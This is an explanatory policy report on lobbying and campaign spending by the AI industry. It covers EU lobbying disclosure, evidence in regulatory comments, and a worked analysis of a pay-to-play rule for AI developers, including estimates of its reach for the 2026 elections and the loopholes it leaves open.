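The European Union's Transparency Register covers organisations that try to influence EU laws and policies, including through public campaigns and commissioned research, however little time they spend on it. Members of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and their closest advisers may discuss policy only with registered lobbyists, and must publish whom they met, when and on what subject. American lobbying reports don't name the officials lobbied or give the dates of meetings.

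These records let outsiders study lobbying on the EU's AI Act while legislators were still negotiating it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies or trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academic researchers.

An imbalance that large suggests officials heard much more from the industry than from anyone else, but it doesn't show who persuaded them. Many more companies than campaign groups expected the Act to affect them, and some officials may have called companies in to question them. The final Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, although several companies and national governments had fought them.

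The register also doesn't show what lobbyists asked for. In June 2023, Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to the Commission the year before. In it, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically be classed as high-risk, a label that would have brought strict requirements. Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation around the time of publication. Time obtained the paper through a freedom of information request. The same kind of request wouldn't have worked for a paper sent to a US senator, because the American freedom of information law doesn't cover Congress.

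A similar American register would tell the public more about AI lobbying than the present one does. It would be even more useful if companies also had to publish the amendments and position papers they give to legislators. Rival companies and independent experts could then challenge misleading claims before legislators vote.

### Evidence from companies and from independent experts

Federal agencies already publish much of the written advice they receive. Before adopting a rule, an agency usually has to invite public comments and consider them. Scholars have worried that companies could use this process to overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

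Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. A few organisations accounted for more than half of all self-citations.

This is reassuring about one channel of influence, but the study measured what commenters cited, not whom the agencies believed. A company's most persuasive evidence may be its own unpublished test results, which wouldn't appear as a citation. The company can also save its best arguments for a private meeting. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses influenced final rules more than other commenters did, so agencies may give weight to a company's views even when it cites little.

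Officials who depend on companies for technical advice could get more of it from independent experts. Congress had its own technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), until it closed the office in 1995. The Government Accountability Office now does some of the same work. OTA cost about $22 million a year, or perhaps $47 million at today's prices. The 11 technology companies in Issue One's count and their trade associations spent almost as much, $41.8 million, on lobbying in the first half of 2026.

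Some evidence suggests that legislatures with more staff rely less on outside groups. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) found that state legislators were more likely to copy bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a business-backed group, when they had little staff help and short sessions. States that spend little on their legislatures may differ in other ways too, but lack of staff is a plausible explanation, since a legislator without staff has few other places to get a draft bill.

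Governments can also pay for outside expertise. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that academics told the Associated Press that AI lobbyists gain an edge over impartial policy groups by presenting their lobbying as education. After the 2008 financial crisis, members of the European Parliament complained that they heard almost entirely from banks, and the EU then helped fund a group called Finance Watch to argue for the public interest. California makes utilities pay the costs of consumer groups that contribute usefully to decisions on electricity prices. A similar scheme for AI would need a fair way to choose the groups, because governments could favour those that agree with them.

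Public funding for experts restricts nobody's speech, so it avoids the constitutional problems of a cap or a ban. Its main difficulty is recruitment, because AI companies pay far more than Congress does, and an expert who joins a Senate committee may soon leave for one of them. Long waiting periods could make this worse if they stopped people from returning to the industry. A ban on working for any AI company would drive away many of the people Congress most needs, though a one-year ban on lobbying former colleagues would have little effect on an engineer.

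## A pay-to-play rule for AI developers, worked through

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proposed a complete pay-to-play rule for AI developers. The closest proposals would strengthen the existing ban on contributions by federal contractors, which matters for AI because several of the largest developers sell to the government. Other campaigns ask candidates to refuse AI money, which requires no new law.

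### What politicians and campaigners have proposed

Bob Bauer, White House counsel under President Obama, wants Congress to strengthen the contractor ban because of AI money. In *The Politics of AI*, Bauer (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that ten AI executives who attended a White House meeting on self-regulation had given $145 million for the midterms. He calls the present ban "astonishingly weak". Corporations already can't give to federal candidates, so the ban on gifts to candidates mainly affects partnerships, sole proprietors and some limited liability companies. But Bauer thinks the courts have left Congress more room to act here than elsewhere in campaign finance, and that the Supreme Court would probably uphold a well-drafted reform.

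Three weeks later, two Democrats, Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Robert Garcia, announced a bill that would apply to contractors in every industry. As Van Hollen's office explains in *Van Hollen, Garcia Announce New Bill* (2026), the Close the Campaign Cash-for-Contracts Loophole Act would extend the ban to contractors' executives, major shareholders and affiliated companies, and keep it in force for a year after a contract ends. A contractor could still give to a non-profit, but the group would have to hold the money separately and couldn't spend it on campaigns. Campaigns that received illegal gifts would have to pass them to the Treasury instead of refunding them. According to Indivisible Twin Cities' *The Elon Musk Loophole* (2026), a major shareholder is anyone who owns at least 5 percent.

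The sponsors had apparently not introduced the bill by 20 November. Raw Story's *Elon Musk loophole that 'almost every person would say stinks'* (2026) presents it as a priority for the new Democratic majorities, but the bill would need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Petry (2026), in *Closing Pay-to-Play Loopholes*, also calls on Congress to expand the contractor ban.

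Some campaign groups want changes that go well beyond contractors. Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending. Move to Amend's *The New Political Kingmakers* proposes a constitutional amendment, H.J.Res. 54, as the answer to money from AI, crypto and gambling companies. The amendment would reserve constitutional rights for human beings and declare that election spending isn't protected speech.

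Neither party appears to have adopted a rule on AI money. In August 2025, Democratic National Committee chair Ken Martin proposed general reforms to limit big money, according to The Nation's *Campaign finance*. Individual politicians have gone further. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said in March 2026 that politicians should promise not to take AI money, Political Bytes (2026) reports. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign backed by more than 50 groups, asks candidates to reject Leading the Future. Its signatories include Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan. In October, Casar, who leads the Progressive Caucus, urged all Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires (Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026)). Republican Senator Josh Hawley told the Financial Times that his party should turn down support from pro-AI super PACs, according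 to AI Directory.

A super PAC doesn't need a candidate's permission to advertise, so a candidate who signs one of these pledges can return a cheque but can't stop the group's advertisements, only disown them. A pledge may still help if it makes a group's support embarrassing enough to lose the candidate votes. QuitGPT's pledge also covers only one of the two big networks, so a signer could accept help from Public First, which AI company staff also fund.

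### What the government could withhold

The finance rules work by stopping a government's payments to a firm. Members of Congress who write AI laws usually pay the developers nothing, so there is no fee to stop. Even a developer with large defence contracts may gain more from a favourable law than it would lose from a time-out.

Suppose a law overriding state AI rules is worth $10 billion to one developer, and a $25 million gift from its president makes the law 3 percentage points more likely to pass. On average, the gift is worth $300 million to the company. If a two-year time-out costs the company $200 million in federal contracts, the gift still pays:

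$300 million − $200 million − $25 million = $75 million.

These figures are invented, but the result is the same whenever the law is worth far more to the developer than its contracts. A developer with no contracts would lose only the gift.

A rule for AI therefore has to be tied to something else that the government gives to particular developers. Contracts are the easiest choice to defend in court, and several of the largest developers have them. But a developer can gain or lose contractor status quickly. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. MF Strategies' *The Impact* reports that this shut the company out of new Pentagon contracts while two court cases continued, one of which had produced a ruling in its favor. Once a developer's last contract ended, a contract-based rule would soon stop applying to it, even if it was still trying to influence AI law. The rule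 would also depend on purchasing decisions by the same administration whose relations with donors it was meant to control.

Licences would cover developers whether or not they sold anything to the government. AI developers generally don't need a licence now, but a bill from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would change that. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before deploying such systems. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department could decide which systems count as advanced and change the threshold over time.

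An approval of this kind, like a casino licence, would be valuable to a single firm, which might try to buy it. But a two-year delay would be an extreme punishment for a $400 cheque and could keep a safe and useful model from the public, so a fine would make more sense. Courts would probably also ask why ordinary contribution limits weren't enough, as the Third Circuit did with Pennsylvania's casinos. Wilkins says the bill is gaining momentum, but it isn't yet clear whether moderate Democrats will support it.

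The government could also withhold seats on official advisory bodies, like those Zuckerberg, Huang and Andreessen hold at the White House. Anyone who gave more than a set amount to the president's campaign or a supporting super PAC couldn't serve for two years. This restriction would probably be easier to defend than a ban on giving, because nobody has a right to advise the president. It would also cover an investor like Andreessen, whom a contract rule could easily miss, and it would limit agenda-setting, the channel of influence that Wei and colleagues' experts mentioned most often. But losing a seat is a mild penalty, because the donor could still call the president, or the company could send a colleague who hadn't donated.

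Contracts are the best main trigger for now, with advisory seats as an addition. Licences would become a serious option only if Congress created them.

### Drafting the rule

The rule would apply to any company that held, or was seeking, federal AI contracts worth at least $250,000 in total. Washington, D.C. chose that threshold for its own contractors in 2018, according to Inside Political Law (2018). A Rhode Island bill that Inside Political Law described in 2013 set the threshold at $5,000, which would cover many small suppliers with little political influence. The threshold should count free or discounted services at their normal price, or a developer could avoid the rule by charging agencies almost nothing. The rule should also cover parent companies and subsidiaries, to prevent a repeat of the Chevron case.

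The rule would cover the same executives and sales staff as the SEC's adviser rule. The Rhode Island bill also included officers' spouses and minor children, and Connecticut has a similar provision that the Second Circuit upheld. Covering spouses is especially important for AI money because half of the Brockmans' $25 million came from Anna Brockman. Deciding which owners to cover is harder. Connecticut sets the threshold at 5 percent of a company and New Jersey at 10 percent. Indivisible Twin Cities, which supports the Van Hollen bill, suggests exempting institutions that invest passively, so that the rule doesn't inadvertently cover index funds.

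A pay-to-play rule that covers fewer officials would be safer in court but would do less to limit capture. The Rhode Island bill applied only to contributions to the officeholder responsible for awarding the contract. A federal version would cover the president and perhaps members of the committees that control defence spending. But many of the lawmakers who write AI bills sit on other committees, so a rule this narrow would not protect them from the developers' influence.

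Super PACs make the choice harder still, because one committee may support dozens of candidates. Donors can't always know in advance which candidates a super PAC will support, so they could unexpectedly trigger a rule that counted only money spent on covered officials. Counting every gift to a super PAC active in federal elections would be simpler, but it would make the rule much broader and more likely to be struck down under SpeechNow.

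The finance rule's de minimis limit of $350 would work for gifts to candidates. The SEC has asked about raising that limit to $3,500, but federal candidates already can't accept more than that per election from one person. An AI rule with the higher limit would therefore add no restriction. The limit for super PACs could be $5,000 a year, as it was for all political committees before 2010.

A company that broke the rule would get no federal payments for AI services for two years, with an exception for small mistakes that it reports promptly. The penalty should apply automatically, because a president with discretion over it could punish companies whose executives supported his opponents and forgive the rest. The D.C. Council's law instead lets officials decide whether to cancel a contractor's existing contracts and disqualify it from new ones for four years.

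Even an automatic penalty would affect companies very unequally. Losing a $200 million contract would cost a developer worth $1 trillion about 0.02 percent of its value. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is in a different position. Indivisible Twin Cities cites Bloomberg Government's figure of $5.9 billion in defence obligations to the company during the first nine months of the 2026 financial year. If a time-out covered all of SpaceX's defence work at that rate, it would cost:

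($5.9 billion ÷ 9) × 24 = $15.7 billion.

That is about 35 times what Elon Musk spent on the midterms, so it should deter him. But the government might not be able to launch its satellites without SpaceX, so it would probably have to grant a waiver. Waivers would give officials another valuable favour to trade.

### How much of the 2026 money the rule would reach

The rule's reach depends mostly on whether it covers super PACs and executives. Suppose Congress had passed one of three versions before the 2026 cycle. The narrowest covers only gifts to candidates. A broader version adds gifts to super PACs from contractors' own funds, and the broadest also covers such gifts from contractors' executives and their spouses.

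The estimate starts with the $207 million that AI-industry sources gave to 851 federal recipients. That total excludes Musk's giving, the companies' state committees and Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action. The estimate assumes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity were all contractors throughout the cycle and that the rule would reach every AI-linked gift to a candidate. The second assumption overstates the rule's reach, because some of those gifts came from people it wouldn't cover.

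Citation Needed doesn't give a total for gifts to candidates, but its list of recipients sets an upper limit. The 50 largest recipients of all kinds got $195.5 million. Seventeen of them were candidates other than Trump, and together they received $2.5 million. Trump is left out because his $42 million went almost entirely to supporting committees. The 801 recipients outside the top 50 shared about $11.5 million. If all of them were candidates, the total for candidates other than Trump would be about $14 million.

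| Version | Money it adds | Total reached | Share of $207 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to candidates | $14.0 million at most | $14.0 million | 7% at most |
| Also contractors' gifts to super PACs | $0.1 million (Perplexity) | $14.1 million | 7% |
| Also executives' gifts to super PACs | $26.0 million (the Brockmans and Dario Amodei) | $40.1 million | 19% |

Extending the rule to cover contractors' gifts to super PACs makes almost no difference, partly because the FEC already applies the ban on contributions by federal contractors to those gifts. The law firm Steptoe notes that a deliberate violation can be a crime. Without the ban, OpenAI and Anthropic might have given company money to super PACs.

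Extending the rule to executives nearly triples the total it covers but still leaves out about four-fifths of the money. The largest omission is the $50 million that Andreessen and Horowitz gave to Leading the Future. Covering them as investors would raise the total to $90.1 million, or 44 percent of the money. Without their $50 million or Anna Brockman's gift, the total would be $27.6 million, or 13 percent.

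The $42 million for Trump's committees is the main uncertainty, because the recipient list doesn't separate executives' gifts from investors'. If contractors' executives gave all of it, the broadest version of the rule would cover $82.1 million, or 40 percent. That version would also cover some gifts to parties' super PACs, which the table leaves out.

Including Musk changes the result completely. He runs SpaceX and would be covered both as an executive and as a major owner. Adding his $446 million to both sides gives:

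($40.1 million + $446 million) ÷ ($207 million + $446 million) = 74 percent.

So the same rule covers a fifth of the money under one definition of the AI industry and three-quarters under another. Supporters of the Van Hollen bill have good reason to use Musk as their example. But if lawmakers mainly want to limit the money behind Leading the Future, the bill would do much less than they might expect from that example.

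Neither figure measures how much money the rule would stop. An executive could decide the gift was worth more than the contract, or the money could go through a channel the rule doesn't cover.

### Likely routes round it

Investors could avoid the rule most easily. A fund that owns 4 percent of a developer would fall below the 5 percent threshold, and so would its partners, even if the stake were worth billions of dollars. Lowering the threshold to 1 percent would cover more of them, but also many people with no say in the company. Executives could also stop giving to super PACs and buy advertisements themselves. A rule against that would restrict independent spending by individuals, which the Supreme Court has protected since Buckley.

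A developer could pass money through trade associations and other non-profits. It might pay larger dues to an association that held no contracts, and the association could fund a super PAC. The Van Hollen bill tries to prevent this by making non-profits keep contractors' money away from campaigns. But this would only write into law the terms Anthropic already has with Public First Action, which still free other donors' money for elections. In November 2025, before Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, the New York Times reported that senior Anthropic employees were discussing ways to spend money on politics. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* said a network that hid its donors could help the company get around the contractor ban.

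An undisclosed gift may also go unpunished because nobody finds out about it in time. *Larry Ellison quietly gave $45 million to a pro-Trump group* (Lake, 2026) reports such a gift by the co-founder of Oracle. Oracle later won a leading role in a $500 billion AI building project, though the order of events doesn't show that the gift bought anything. The bill could cover a similar gift because Ellison is a major Oracle shareholder, but officials would need to know about it, so a pay-to-play rule depends on disclosure of the kind Arizona requires.

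Companies can also donate through affiliates, as Chevron did. Public Citizen asked the FEC to end this practice, according to Truthout's *Public Citizen Calls on FEC to Close Absurd Corporate Loophole*. The bill would end it for affiliated corporations, but not necessarily for separate companies that share a founder. A week before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., according to the Brennan Center. It is the company's only disclosed federal contribution. OpenAI and Tools for Humanity are separate businesses, so to reach that donation the rule would have to cover any company that a contractor's executive controls. Even that might not be enough if Altman could show that others decided to make the donation.

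Finally, donors can give an official things other than campaign contributions. Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* counts $21.6 million from large technology companies for Trump's inauguration. Tech Oversight Project's *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026) cites a Washington Post investigation that found technology companies and their executives had committed more than $126 million to the new White House ballroom, out of $333 million raised. Those commitments alone are more than three times the $40.1 million that the broadest version would reach. Google's $22 million for the ballroom would be especially awkward to classify because it was part of a settlement of a lawsuit Trump had brought against YouTube. Indivisible Twin Cities wants the law to cover inaugural funds and other projects that a president controls. This would be worth doing even if Congress did nothing about super PACs, because these gifts benefit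 the official who oversees the contracts.

| Route | Does the Van Hollen bill close it? |
|---|---|
| Investors with less than 5 percent | No |
| Executives' own advertisements | Probably not, if the bill covers only gifts |
| Trade associations and non-profits | Partly, since other donors' money remains free |
| Corporate affiliates | Yes |
| Separate companies with the same founder | Probably not |
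| Inaugural funds and the ballroom | Not clearly |

### Side effects and defenders' replies

In 2026, the rule would have affected opponents of stricter AI regulation more than supporters. The broadest version covers $25.1 million of the $75.9 million given to Leading the Future and its super PACs, about a third. Of the roughly $26.3 million that Public First's super PACs received, it clearly covers only Amodei's $1 million, or 4 percent. Critics could still object that the rule would silence developers who want stricter regulation. Amodei couldn't support a candidate who favoured safety testing without putting Anthropic's contracts at risk, while an investor without contracts could spend $25 million against the same candidate.

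That comparison could change if Public First Action had to name its donors. Brad Carson, who runs the group, said in an article republished by Representative Ted Lieu's office that its donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. The rule would stop only the executives among them from giving. Defenders of the rule can reply that a fair rule shouldn't depend on which side loses more money. A developer that wants stricter laws could still say so publicly and send its experts to Congress.

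The rule would also shift influence towards rich people who don't work for contractors. Andreessen and Horowitz would become more important to Leading the Future if the Brockmans stopped giving, and Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, would be unaffected. Extending the rule to contractors' owners would reduce this advantage, but billionaires with no stake in a contractor could still give. Only a general cap on gifts to super PACs would treat all these donors alike, and courts have so far rejected such caps.

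An executive may object that working for a contractor shouldn't take away her right to give to causes she believes in. Indivisible Twin Cities answers that the restriction ends a year after the contract does and that she can still speak and volunteer. It also concedes that how far courts would extend the present ban to owners and executives is "a real legal question". Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center argues that contractors "routinely exploit" gaps in the ban, and that courts have long upheld it as a protection against companies buying influence over contracts. Ghosh's argument is stronger for a chief executive who negotiates with the Pentagon than for a shareholder who has never met an official.

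Singling out AI would be the easiest of these problems to avoid. Bauer considers AI companies a special case because of their wealth and the effects their products could have on the economy and politics. But an oil company or an aircraft maker can also give money to win a contract, and a court might treat an AI-only law as punishment for an unpopular industry, as in the Illinois cannabis case. The Van Hollen bill would cover the same AI developers through rules that apply to every contractor, including those that don't call themselves AI developers, so courts and agencies wouldn't have to decide which companies count as AI developers.
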